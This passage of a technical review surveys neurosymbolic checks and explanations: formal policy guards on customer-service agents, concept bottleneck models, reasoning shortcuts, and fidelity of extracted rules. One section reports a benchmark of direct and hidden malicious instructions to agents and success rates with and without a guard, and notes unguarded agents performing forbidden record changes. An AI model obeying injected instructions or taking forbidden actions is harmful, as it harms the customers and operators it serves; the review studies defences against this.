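With the checks, the violation rate was zero by construction because the same code detects and blocks violations. Task completion is therefore the more informative result. It rose in every test, though the airline gains could be due to chance. The experiment did not separately count harmless actions that the checks blocked. The researchers estimated that each benchmark run cost about $80, which limited the number of models and repetitions.

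Some of the checks still rely on information supplied by the agent. For example, the check before a cancellation compares the ticket's owner with a user number that the agent fills in. The comparison is exact, but it cannot establish who the customer is.

In *LeanGuard*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) take such facts from the database and a record of earlier events, never from the agent's own statements. They write the policy in Lean, the language AlphaProof uses for its proofs. A rule can refer to earlier events, for example by allowing the agent to change an order only if it has already looked that order up. If a necessary fact is missing, the system denies the action.

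Their theorem states that any action the program allows satisfies the formal meaning of the policy. This rules out bugs in the part of the program that applies the rules. But like a shield's guarantee, it depends on accurate facts, a correct policy, and every consequential action passing through the check. A language model drafted the rules from the benchmark's English policies, and the researchers corrected them by hand. In the experiments, another model simulated the screen on which customers confirm an action, so the evidence of a customer's confirmation could also be wrong.

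Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models on 278 customer-service tasks in retail, airlines and telecoms. Unguarded agents carried out at least 33 forbidden actions that changed something, in 28 of 1,390 runs. Agents guarded by LeanGuard carried out none. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the guard and 70.9% with it, a difference that chance could explain. The guard's effect on task completion ranged across models from a gain of 4.4 percentage points to a loss of 6.5.

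The version of LeanGuard in this comparison blocked 719 calls, while unguarded agents completed only 33 forbidden actions. Many blocked calls were repeats or would probably have failed anyway because they named tools the agent did not have. The number of blocked calls is therefore a poor measure of the harm a guard prevents.

A second benchmark, DTap, tests agents against malicious instructions that come from the user or are hidden in data the agent reads. In this test, LeanGuard permitted agents to read records but not to change anything.

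| Outcome on DTap | No guard | LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Hidden attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

Most of the lost tasks required changing a record, so the permissions account for much of both the protection and the drop in completed tasks. In telecoms, where harmless tasks rarely needed changes, agents completed about 75% of them with or without the guard, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. Sankar and colleagues say that the overall results overstate the protection that a policy allowing legitimate changes would give. The guard cannot stop harm in the text of a reply. Among customer-service and travel attacks of that kind, 30.2% succeeded with the guard and 41.0% without it.

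### Whether the reasons help anyone

All these systems can report which rule led to a verdict. Chatterji and colleagues call their traces easier to audit and edit than a judge's verdict, Su and colleagues call their results more interpretable, and An and colleagues call theirs auditable. None of these experiments measured whether the traces helped people find more errors or find them faster.

Chatterji and colleagues support their claim with two sample traces, the balloon example and a request for someone else's official record. XSTest labels the second request unsafe, but the system gave only a 6% probability that it was harmful. Given that estimate, the system applied the rules correctly and let the chatbot keep its answer. The trace helped the researchers see that the system had misread the facts, and they suggested new facts for it to check, such as whether the user has authorisation.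 But they already knew that the benchmark counted the answer as an error. A reviewer without that knowledge would see a request rated as probably harmless and a conclusion consistent with that rating. The researchers also think the benchmark's label is debatable, since the chatbot had only directed the user to the appropriate government office.

Several studies instead tested whether a language model can use a checker's reasons for rejecting its text. Su and colleagues took nine instructions that GPT-4.1 had failed to follow and told it which requirement it had broken. Its text then passed the NSVIF checker on all nine within four more attempts. When they told it only that the text had failed, it never passed on three of the nine in 15 attempts, and it needed 11 attempts on another. This is direct evidence that the details help, but the sample is tiny, and success meant only passing NSVIF's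 own check.

An and colleagues report a larger gain without a comparison of this kind. On policies from six businesses, the share of answers that their system confirmed rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds of revision with its feedback. The system was again grading answers rewritten to satisfy it. On the 563-pair benchmark, the share rose from 10.5% to 23.6% after ten rounds. Three language-model judges rejected roughly four in ten of the revised answers that Amazon's system had approved, although these judges also reject many valid answers. The feedback did not often lead the system to approve answers to questions that the documents could not answer. It approved a revised answer to one of 14 such questions, while the language-model judges approved nine.

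Hong and colleagues suggest that their checks raised task completion because the error messages told agents why an action failed, so the agents could try a permitted one. They inferred this from logs and did not test checks without explanations. Sankar and colleagues tested this by comparing a bare denial with one that named the broken rule and gave a hint. With the explanation, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, and the share of denied actions that agents later carried out properly rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. Task completion rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be due to chance.

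Sankar and colleagues also tested a method that did not rely on the model to interpret the reason for a denial. A program searched for a small change that would make the denied action permissible, and proved that the policy allowed the changed action. Of 252 denials caused by a wrong value, such as a refund to the wrong payment method, it found a fix for 88, typically in 2 milliseconds. They ran the search on recorded denials, so it is not known whether the fixes would have helped the agents or matched what customers wanted.

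Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) did test people in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, using policies that control who can use which resources in a cloud system. Their tool calculates exactly which requests a policy allows, and a language model then simplifies the description. The tool measures how closely the simplified version matches the policy and uses the exact one if the match is too poor. With these descriptions, people's accuracy on the hardest part of reviewing a policy change rose from 39% to 93%, and they reported less mental effort. Unlike the traces above, which explain a single verdict, these descriptions summarise everything a policy allows.

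## Experiments on whether concepts mean what they say and can be corrected

Researchers have checked whether networks' concepts match their names by comparing them with human labels. They have also tested controllability directly by changing a concept or rule and seeing whether the answer changes as it should.

### Correcting a concept by hand

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that people can correct while using them. The first stage of a concept bottleneck model turns an input x into scores for named concepts, ĉ = g(x). The second stage calculates the answer from those scores alone, ŷ = f(ĉ). For a knee x-ray, the ten concepts include bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the answer is an arthritis grade from 0 to 3. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she can change the bone spur score, and the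 model recalculates the grade. Both stages learn from data, so the model has no written rules.

Training requires a label for every concept as well as for the answer. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using these labels:

- Independent training teaches the two stages separately, and the second stage learns from the true concept values.
- Sequential training teaches the first stage, then teaches the second stage from the first one's predictions.
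- Joint training teaches both stages at once by minimising the answer error plus λ times the concept error.

On the x-rays, all three models had a typical error of 0.42 to 0.44 in the grade, about the same as an ordinary network. For photographs of 200 bird species, the three models used 112 concepts such as wing colour. The joint model misidentified 19.9% of the birds and the other two about 24%, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

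To test corrections, Koh and colleagues simulated a user who always supplied the value recorded in the dataset. Correcting two of the ten x-ray concepts lowered the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. The bird models needed corrections to several groups of concepts before accuracy rose much, partly because the simulated user chose groups at random and many were irrelevant to the bird shown. Koh and colleagues suggest that a radiologist working with such a model might do better than either alone, but say they would need more careful studies with people to show this.

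A model's accuracy before correction did not reliably predict how much corrections would help. On the x-rays, the independent model was slightly worse than the others at first but the best once the user had corrected all ten concepts, probably because its second stage had learned from true values. Replacing the second stage with a simpler, linear one made corrections less effective, even though accuracy beforehand was similar, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

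### Scores that carry more than the concept

Corrections can also fail because of leakage, in which a concept's score contains information beyond what its name describes. Suppose a car's network gives "red light" a score of 0.90 at an ordinary red light and 0.99 when an ambulance is also approaching from behind. The second stage can learn to make the car pull over whenever the score exceeds 0.95, although "ambulance" is not among the concepts. If a driver then confirms an ordinary red light by setting the score to 1, the car pulls over even though there is no ambulance. Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated leakage in concept models in 2021.

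Some of Koh and colleagues' results are consistent with leakage. Joint training lets the concept scores adapt to the answer, and a larger λ keeps them closer to the concepts. Reducing λ from 1 to 0.01 on the x-rays made the scores match the true concepts less well, and replacing them with the true values then slightly increased the error. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used the same λ values as Koh and colleagues' main experiments, 1 for x-rays and 0.01 for birds, and acknowledges that results depend heavily on λ.

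On the bird data, the joint model's error rate was about four percentage points lower than the independent model's, although the two predicted the concepts almost equally well. The joint model's second stage received raw scores, which have no upper or lower limit. When Koh and colleagues converted these scores to probabilities, the error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%, but corrections worked better. They suspect that the conversion makes training harder, so the loss of accuracy does not prove that the raw scores were leaking information. Independent training gives the second stage only the true concept values, so it cannot learn to use leaked information.

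### Right answers from wrong concepts

Systems with written rules usually learn their concepts without concept labels, which leaves room for reasoning shortcuts. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, introduce rsbench, a set of tasks for measuring how often trained models get the answers right and the concepts wrong. They tested five models:

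- DeepProbLog applies the rules to the network's probabilities.
- Logic Tensor Networks (LTN) translates the rules into fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true.
- A concept bottleneck model replaces the rules with a learned layer and receives labels for some of the concepts.
- An ordinary network predicts the answer directly.
- CLIP, a foundation model pretrained on images and text, processes the images for another network that predicts the answer.

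The table gives F1 scores for answers and concepts on three tasks: adding two handwritten digits, deciding whether two pictures of coloured shapes fit a common pattern, and choosing a car's actions in computer-generated street scenes.

| Model | Sums, answers | Sums, concepts | Shapes, answers | Shapes, concepts | Driving, answers | Driving, concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
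| LTN | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Ordinary network | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| CLIP | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.43 |

DeepProbLog got most of the sums right while misreading nearly all the digits. It used only about half of the ten digit labels, so it must have given several digits the same label. The concept bottleneck model had the best concept scores on every task, but it had the advantage of receiving labels for about 100 examples in the first task, 20 in the second and 700 in the third. Its poor answers on the shapes probably came from its final layer, which was too simple for the pattern.

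CLIP answered almost every question about shapes correctly, but its concept score was only 0.32. Pretraining on a large collection of images therefore did not give it the intended concepts. However, neither CLIP nor the ordinary network outputs named concepts, so Bortolotti and colleagues had to infer them from the networks' internal activity, which can add errors. A newer foundation model that names objects directly might do better.

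In *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) found the same gap in a simpler task. Their networks learned from four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. These sums determine the meanings of 0 and 1, but a network can read 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3 and still get every sum right. They then tested the networks on new sums of the same digits, such as 1 + 3.

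BEARS, described earlier, averages several networks trained to learn different groundings. In the table, calibration error is the gap between a model's confidence in its concepts and its accuracy, and 0 is the best score.

| Method | Training sums correct | Digits correct | New sums correct | Concept calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 98% | 43% | 6% | 0.69 |
| Semantic loss | 99% | 43% | 1% | 0.71 |
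| LTN | 98% | 42% | 6% | 0.70 |
| DeepProbLog with BEARS | 99% | 43% | 6% | 0.37 |
| Semantic loss with BEARS | 99% | 43% | 1% | 0.38 |
| LTN with BEARS | 99% | 43% | 8% | 0.36 |

The first two columns come from fresh images of the sums used in training. All six systems would therefore have passed an ordinary accuracy test, although they failed on almost every new sum. Random guessing among the nine possible sums would be right 11% of the time, so the systems were making consistent mistakes.

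In real driving scenes, DeepProbLog scored 0.72 for its actions and 0.34 for its concepts. BEARS lowered the action score to 0.70, raised the concept score to 0.42, and reduced the concept calibration error from 0.84 to 0.58.

### Changing the rule

Bembenek and Murray (2024), in *Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers*, suggest a test for such errors. Suppose a network reads two handwritten digits and a program adds them. If the network reads the digits correctly, an engineer can replace a + b with a − b and get a working subtraction system without further training. If it reads a 3 and a 5 as two 4s, the sum is still 8, but the difference is 0 instead of −2.

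They call a model symbol correct on an image x if the symbols it produces, s(x), are the intended ones, α(x). A new program p′ then receives exactly the input its author expected:

p′(s(x)) = p′(α(x))

The new answer is correct if p′ is correct. Correct answers from the old program do not guarantee that the new answer is correct, because several different inputs can produce the same output.

Bembenek and Murray argue for the subtraction test and measure the accuracy of the digits directly. They trained addition systems by three methods, each from 100 random starting points. In 7 runs of one method and 6 of another, the share of correct sums exceeded the share of correctly read digit pairs by at least 30 percentage points. The third method, which at first relies little on the network's guesses, had no such runs. In a second experiment, where the network started from a well-trained state and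 both digits in every pair were the same, the third method had 10 such runs and the other two had none.

In the failed runs, the networks read some digits too high in some images and too low by the same amount in others. These errors cancelled to give the right sum on only about half the test pairs, so an engineer would have noticed the problem from the sums alone. The systems that Marconato and colleagues trained on four sums are more worrying because they got almost all their test answers right.

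Bortolotti and colleagues took models trained on street scenes with the ordinary traffic rules and tested them with rules that let an ambulance cross red lights in an emergency. DeepProbLog's score for its actions fell from 0.80 to 0.62, and LTN's from 0.82 to 0.72. A rule-based system that read every concept correctly would have scored 1 under both sets of rules, because the labels follow from the concepts and the rules. Changing the rules therefore gave the engineer partial control, and misread concepts made the models less accurate under the new rules than under the old ones.

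The other three models have no written rules to replace. The ordinary network fell from 0.93 to 0.47 and the concept bottleneck model from 0.60 to 0.45, but CLIP fell only from 0.90 to 0.81. CLIP scored higher on the ambulance task than either rule-based system, even though it could not be given the new rules. A small drop is therefore not enough to show that a model followed an edit, because the old and new rules may often require the same action.

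### Modules that do each other's work

Some systems divide the reasoning among several small networks, each named for its task. A neural module network turns the sentence "All the dogs are black" into a program that finds the dogs, selects the black ones, and compares the number of black dogs with the total number of dogs. The modules usually learn only from whether the final answer is right, even though the program looks like an explanation of that answer.

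*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the modules did what their names suggest. For 536 sentences about pairs of photographs, people drew boxes around the objects that each module should have selected. The paper calls agreement with these boxes "faithfulness", though it measures how well each module's output matches its name. The highest possible score was 0.89, because the software that proposed candidate boxes to the modules missed some objects.

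| System | Answers correct | Agreement with human boxes (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible counting module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Plain sum as the counting module | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Restricted counting module | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Restricted module, pretraining on labelled objects | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| The same, with unrelated words hidden | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The flexible counting module could use the image's visual features, so it could find and filter objects itself. In one case it counted three objects correctly even though the "find" module had given it meaningless probabilities. The restricted module uses only the probabilities from the earlier modules and the overlap between boxes, so the earlier modules have to do more of the finding and filtering.

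Hiding words prevented another kind of mistake. When the module that had to find llamas received a sentence about llamas eating, it selected none of the llamas in the picture, presumably because it was looking for llamas that were eating. It found them when it received only the word "llamas". The best system was 2.5 percentage points less accurate than the flexible one, and with a score of 0.47 it still made many wrong selections. It scored 0.71 on dogs but only 0.05 on safety pins.

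Supervising individual modules also helped on questions about written passages. It reduced the modules' error measure from 11.2 to 6.5, while the answer score rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7.

Subramanian and colleagues found that better grounding did not always help models handle new kinds of problem. The image system with the worst grounding tended to do best on longer programs or new combinations of modules. But supervision helped on the written passages, where they trained a system on questions about maximums and tested it on questions about minimums. Supervising the modules raised its score from 32.3 to 78.3.

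### How well remedies have worked

Marconato and colleagues also tested whether BEARS's uncertainty estimates help people choose what to label, using pictures of coloured shapes. They started with labels for ten red squares, then repeatedly revealed the shape and colour of the ten objects the system was least certain about. With BEARS, concept accuracy passed 90% after 50 queries. DeepProbLog alone levelled off at about 75%, no better than with randomly chosen objects, because its confidence did not indicate which concepts were wrong. All versions answered the main question well throughout, so their answers would not have shown which versions needed more labels.

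BEARS estimates uncertainty without concept labels, but its training time grows with the number of networks. Marconato and colleagues used five networks for the digits and shapes, and 20 for the real driving scenes.

Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, tried to remove shortcuts by changing how training uses the rules. Their method, MatLP, stores the rules in a matrix and links each output of the network to one logical statement. They tested it on the same four sums of digits from 0 to 4, then added more sums. The table shows the percentage of digits that each method read correctly. NeurASP is an older method that uses a logic solver during training.

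| Method | Four sums | Also 0 + 2 | Also 0 + 2, 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| LTN | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| Semantic loss | 19.1 | 19.1 | 27.1 |
| NeurASP, rules as arithmetic | 41.0 | 41.1 | 99.5 |
| NeurASP, digit pairs listed | 41.1 | 97.4 | 99.3 |
| MatLP | 41.1 | 68.3 | 99.5 |

With four sums, the best methods scored about as well as a network that reads only the 0s and 1s correctly. Adding the sum 0 + 2 = 2 determines the meaning of 2, and the original sums then determine 3 and 4. No shortcut then fits the data perfectly, yet most methods still misread many digits. These errors must come from training that failed to find the right solution, so extra rules may not fix them.

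Two details make the comparison less clear. DeepProbLog read 43% of the digits correctly when Marconato and colleagues trained it on the same four sums, so its score of 0.2% here may reflect how it was set up. In the worked example for MatLP, the rule for a sum of 5 requires the digits to be 2 and 3 instead of allowing any pair that adds up to 5, which comes close to labelling the digits.

Takemura and Inoue also removed all labels for the digit 6 and instead gave the systems the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. A network can obey this rule without learning anything about 6s by never reading an upside-down image as a 9. The network trained with semantic loss did this on every test image and recognised none of the 6s. MatLP recognised 92.3% of them, and DeepStochLog, an older method based on probabilistic grammars, recognised 97.7%. On a different collection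 of handwritten digits, MatLP's figure fell to 42.4% and DeepStochLog's to 56.6%.

Takemura and Inoue credit much of MatLP's success to its one-to-one link between outputs and logical statements, but they conclude that the link alone is not enough and that how a system learns from the rules also matters. NeurASP has a similar link but recognised no 6s, and DeepStochLog did best with a different design. All these experiments used handwritten digits, so they give little indication of how well MatLP would work on street scenes.

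### When an edit gives control

Correcting a concept can change the answer only if the answer depends on that concept. The most accurate bird model that Koh and colleagues tested, with an error of 16.2%, predicted the concepts and the species in parallel, so correcting the wing colour would not change the predicted species. Some designs send the image to the final stage along with the concepts, which can make up for a concept that the designers left out. A correction then has some effect, but the final stage may still use information about the wing that it gets directly from the image.

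Even without such a bypass, the concept must have its intended meaning, and the later stage must respond properly to the corrected value. The experiments suggest checking both directly. An engineer can compare a sample of concepts with human labels, including combinations rare in training, then correct some of the wrong ones and measure how often the answer improves. These checks would have revealed the problem in the x-ray model whose error rose when it received the true concepts.

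For a written rule, the engineer can prepare test cases in which the old and new rules require different actions. Tests of an ambulance's emergency rule should include roads with a red light and no pedestrian, and roads with a pedestrian and no red light. The engineer only needs to label the correct action, not the concepts. These tests would expose a network that classifies pedestrians as red lights. Passing them would support that edit, but a later rule could depend on a distinction they didn't cover.

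## Measurements of how well extracted rules and logical reasons match the network

Most networks have no written rules that an engineer can edit. Researchers get logical reasons from these networks in two main ways. They extract rules that imitate all of a network's decisions, or they calculate which inputs were enough to force one particular decision.

### TREPAN: copying a network into a tree

Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, copy a network into a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of questions until it reaches an answer. Their method, TREPAN, uses only the network's answers, so it works with any kind of classifier:

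1. It replaces the label of each training example with the network's answer.
2. It finds the branch with the most room for improvement, by multiplying the share of cases that reach the branch by the share of those on which tree and network disagree.
3. It generates extra cases that would reach this branch and queries the network about them, until it has at least 1,000 cases.
4. It adds the question that best separates the network's answers, then returns to step 2. It stops when the tree has 15 questions or when almost every case in each branch has the same answer.

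A question in a TREPAN tree can have several parts, such as "does the applicant have at least two of these: a steady income, savings, no debts?" The extra cases TREPAN generates matter because an ordinary tree has few examples left in its lower branches. But TREPAN draws each feature separately, so some of these cases combine values that rarely occur together.

Fidelity is the share of test cases on which the tree gives the same answer as the network. C4.5, in the table, is a standard method that learns a tree directly from the data.

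| Dataset | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Questions in TREPAN's tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

On the promoter task, the tree agreed with the correct labels more often than with the network. Because there are only two possible answers, both were wrong in (9.4 + 12.4 − 14.3)/2, or about 3.8%, of cases. The network was wrong in 9.4% of cases, so the tree reproduced only about 40% of its mistakes, compared with about 90% for heart disease by the same calculation. The promoter tree is therefore much less useful than the heart disease tree for understanding why the network makes mistakes.

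### How a high score can mislead

If a network approves 9,500 of 10,000 loan applications, a tree that always answers "approve" has a fidelity of 95%, but it explains none of the 500 refusals, which are the decisions people are most likely to question. Reporting fidelity separately for each answer shows the problem, because the tree scores 100% on approvals and 0% on refusals.

Fidelity also differs from faithfulness. Suppose that in the test data, applicants have savings if and only if they have steady jobs. A network that uses only savings and a tree that uses only jobs would agree on every case. The tree would have perfect fidelity but give false reasons for the network's decisions, and the two would disagree about an applicant who lost her job but kept her savings.

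Kopanja, Savić and Longo (2025), in *CORTEX*, present a method for lopsided data like the loans. It also fits a tree to the network's answers, but it charges more for mistakes about rare answers. If N_i cases have answer i, the cost of giving one of them answer j instead is:

C(i, j) = (N_i + N_j) / N_i

Calling a refused loan "approved" therefore carries a penalty of 10,000/500 = 20, while the opposite mistake carries a penalty of 10,000/9,500, or about 1.05. Always answering "approve" now gives a total penalty of 500 × 20 = 10,000, the same as always answering "refuse". In a branch with 20 refusals and 100 approvals, the penalty would be 400 for "approve" and only about 105 for "refuse", so CORTEX labels the branch "refuse". This lowers overall fidelity in order to catch more of the refusals.

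Kopanja and colleagues tested CORTEX on eight datasets, using networks with two hidden layers. Each row is an average over 100 runs.

| Dataset (number of classes) | Network accuracy | CORTEX accuracy | CORTEX fidelity | CORTEX rules | Rules from an ordinary tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone (29) | 26.7% | 26.5% | 84.1% | 42 | 157 |
| Contraception (3) | 54.0% | 54.1% | 83.6% | 18 | 86 |
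| Credit (2) | 73.9% | 69.5% | 87.5% | 12 | 38 |
| Mushrooms (2) | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 10 | 16 |
| Page layout (5) | 96.2% | 94.8% | 97.9% | 18 | 34 |
| Waveforms (3) | 78.9% | 77.3% | 88.8% | 53 | 175 |
| Wine (7) | 48.6% | 47.9% | 85.7% | 22 | 144 |
| Yeast (10) | 58.4% | 56.8% | 91.3% | 37 | 66 |

In the abalone row, the rules match the network fairly closely even though the network is usually wrong, which shows how far fidelity and accuracy can differ. CORTEX produced far fewer rules than the ordinary tree, which had a fidelity of 100% on every dataset. That perfect score is suspect because Kopanja and colleagues fitted the rules to the network's answers on the test data and apparently measured fidelity on the same data, where a large enough tree can memorise the answers. Fidelity on new cases would probably be lower for both methods. The paper also doesn't report fidelity for each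 class, so the table cannot show whether the cost formula helped with rare answers. The comparison includes TREPAN too, but its count of 1,505 to 1,530 rules on every dataset, however simple, looks like a counting error.

Some studies infer fidelity from accuracy. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) describes its extracted rules as having high fidelity because their accuracy was close to the network's. In one design, the network was right in 96.3% of cases and the rules in 94%. With these accuracies, fidelity could be anywhere from 90.3%, if the two are never wrong on the same case, to 97.7%.

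Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026), in *NeuroRule*, evolve rules over 200 generations by selecting those that agree most with a network. They report the rules' accuracy and size but not their fidelity. In one experiment they trained a network on breast-cancer cases with typical values, then tested it on more extreme ones. The network was right in 75.9% of the extreme cases and the rules, which averaged only 1.5 conditions, were right in 92.5%, so the two agreed on at most 83.4% of these cases. The rules cannot explain the network's decisions in the cases where they disagree with it.

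The reverse happened when Kodavanti and colleagues fitted rules to the network's answers on random inputs, as they would have to if the original data were unavailable. The rules usually became less accurate, which the researchers attribute to the network's errors in regions with few training examples. A faithful copy of the network should repeat those errors, even though they make the rules a worse classifier.

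Fidelity is also only an average over sampled cases, whereas a logic solver can check some rules against every possible input. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) calls a rule set exhaustive if it leaves at most one output for each input. The rule "Approve anyone with a guarantor" may be correct for every input, but it isn't exhaustive because it doesn't determine what happens to everyone else. "Always approve" is exhaustive, but it is wrong for any applicant the network refuses.

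### Abductive explanations

A correct rule for a single decision is easier to find than an exhaustive set. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of input features that, held fixed, guarantees the same prediction whatever the other features are. For a classifier κ and an input x, a set of features E is sufficient if:

for every input x′: if x′_i = x_i for all i in E, then κ(x′) = κ(x)

It is minimal if removing any feature would break the guarantee.

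Suppose a network approves a loan if the applicant has a guarantor, or has both a steady income and savings. An applicant has all three. To find an explanation, start with all three features fixed and try to free them one at a time:

- Free the guarantor. Income and savings are still fixed, so the network always approves, and the guarantor can stay free.
- Free the income as well. An applicant with savings but no guarantor or income would be refused, so the income must be fixed again.
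- Free the savings instead. An applicant with only an income would be refused, so the savings must be fixed again.

The explanation is "income and savings". Freeing savings first, then income, gives "guarantor" instead. Both explanations are minimal, but only "guarantor" has the fewest possible features. The reason the applicant receives therefore depends on the order of the search. Both reasons guarantee the network's answer, but neither shows which internal steps produced the approval.

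For a real network, a program writes the weights as equations and has a solver search for an input that matches the fixed features but gets a different answer. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the feature being tested can stay free. The solver's search is hard because a typical unit outputs either its weighted sum or zero, so each unit doubles the number of cases the solver may have to consider. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) notes that such queries are NP-complete, and a simple search needs one for every feature. Its method first explains a smaller, simplified version of the network. An explanation sufficient for the simplified version is also sufficient for the original, though it may contain unnecessary features.

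### How far the solvers scale

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) frees many features at once. In the loan example, any one of the three features can be freed alone, but not all three together, so testing each feature separately is not enough. FAME calculates an upper limit on how much each feature could help a rival answer. If the limits for a group of features add up to less than the network's margin, FAME can safely free the whole group.

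On a small network that classifies handwritten digits, FAME's explanations contained an average of 122 of the 784 pixels and took 5.6 seconds. Those from VeriX+, the leading exact method, contained 160 pixels and took 57 seconds. FAME's sets were smaller even though it doesn't guarantee minimal sets, because a minimal set can be much larger than the smallest one. Both methods' guarantees cover only changes of up to 5% in a pixel's brightness.

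On a slightly deeper image network with five convolutional layers, exact methods consistently ran out of time or memory. FAME's main search took about 32 minutes per image on a data-centre GPU. Its explanations included between about half and three quarters of the pixels, depending on the configuration. The guarantee covered brightness changes of less than 1%.

In *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) produce formulas instead of lists of features, so an explanation can include relations between inputs. To save time, they fix some units in the state those units had for the input being explained, and add the condition for that state to the explanation. For example, if a unit calculates 2x₁ + x₃ and is active for this input, the solver considers only the active case and the explanation gains the condition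 2x₁ + x₃ > 0. They explained decisions of networks with up to 14 layers, while an earlier version of the method never finished on networks with more than four. Some configurations still timed out on the deeper networks.

The resulting formulas can take up megabytes, which is too long for a person to read directly. Kolárik and colleagues use other programs to turn them into pictures, such as a digit with its pixels darkened as far as the formula allows. Even their largest networks are far smaller than a language model, which has billions of weights.

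### Testing heuristic explanations

The most widely used explanation methods give no such guarantee. LIME fits a linear model to the network's responses around one input. SHAP divides the prediction into a contribution from each feature. Anchors searches for an if–then rule that holds for nearly all the cases it samples.

A solver can test whether the features these methods pick out are sufficient to guarantee the network's decision. Suppose a heuristic method explains the loan approval by the applicant's steady income, because most sampled applicants with an income also had savings. The solver would find that the network refuses an applicant with a steady income but no savings or guarantor. If the method instead gave "guarantor and steady income", the explanation would be sufficient, but the income would be redundant.

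Alexey Ignatiev, João Marques-Silva and colleagues ran such checks on explanations that LIME, SHAP and Anchors produced for classifiers built from many decision trees. Many of the explanations had counterexamples, and others included redundant features. Kolárik and colleagues, citing Marques-Silva, also describe the three methods' explanations as often logically inconsistent.

These failures matter most when someone presents the features as a guarantee. An Anchors rule is only meant to hold most of the time, so one rare counterexample doesn't refute it, and a SHAP score isn't meant to show that a feature was sufficient. But a bank that told applicants "your income was enough" would be claiming that their income guaranteed the decision, whatever their other features were.

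### From single explanations to general rules

*From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) combines abductive explanations with rule extraction. The networks it studies classify items in a graph, such as papers linked by citations, using the words in each paper and its neighbours. The classifier is linear, so the method needs no solver. Suppose three words contribute +3, +2 and −1 to the winning class's margin over a rival. If only the first word is fixed, the worst case removes the second and keeps the third, which leaves a margin of 3 − 1 = 2. The margin is still positive, so the first word is sufficient. This guarantee holds only when words are removed, not when new ones are added.

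AXSGC calculates an explanation for every paper in a collection and then trains a decision tree on these explanations. On Cora, a collection of 2,708 papers, its 77 rules had a fidelity of 90.7%, while an earlier method, LogicXGNN, reached 78.6% with 318 rules. On the larger PubMed collection, AXSGC reached 99.9% with 31 rules, and LogicXGNN reached 69.7% with 153.

The comparison probably makes AXSGC look better than it is. Its rules test whether a word occurs in the explanation of the network's decision about a paper, not whether it occurs in the paper itself. Applying the rules to a new paper therefore requires first running the network and explaining its answer, so the rules start with information about the answer they are supposed to reproduce. The individual explanations can also be long. On PubMed, half contained at least 292 paper-word pairs, and the longest contained 45,288.

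### Logic inside the classifier

Another approach is to train a classifier whose last step is logical. A logic explained network takes named concepts as inputs, and its training encourages it to use only a few of them. A program then lists which combinations of concepts lead to each class and simplifies the list into a rule. Gabriele Ciravegna and colleagues, who developed these networks, reported that the networks could classify better than decision trees while giving shorter explanations. But the rule treats each concept as present or absent, while the network uses scores in between, so the rule's fidelity to the network still has to be measured.

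A deep concept reasoner removes this gap by computing its answer from the rule. For each input, a network composes a rule, such as "stop if there is a pedestrian and no barrier", and the system applies it to the concept scores. In tests by Pietro Barbiero and colleagues, it was more accurate than other interpretable concept-based models, and its rules matched the known ones on tasks that had them. The rule faithfully describes the last step, but it doesn't explain why the network composed that rule for this input, or why it detected a pedestrian.

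Explanations can also use an ontology, a formal vocabulary that records how concepts are related, for example that every ambulance is an emergency vehicle. Roberto Confalonieri and colleagues modified TREPAN to prefer questions about more general concepts in an ontology, and tested the resulting trees with people. Pascal Hitzler and colleagues use an ontology to label single units inside a network. A program searches for a description that fits the images a unit responds to strongly but not the others. To test a label, they collect new images that match it and measure the unit's response. A strong response supports the label, but the unit may also respond to other things.

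### Explaining the rules and the network separately

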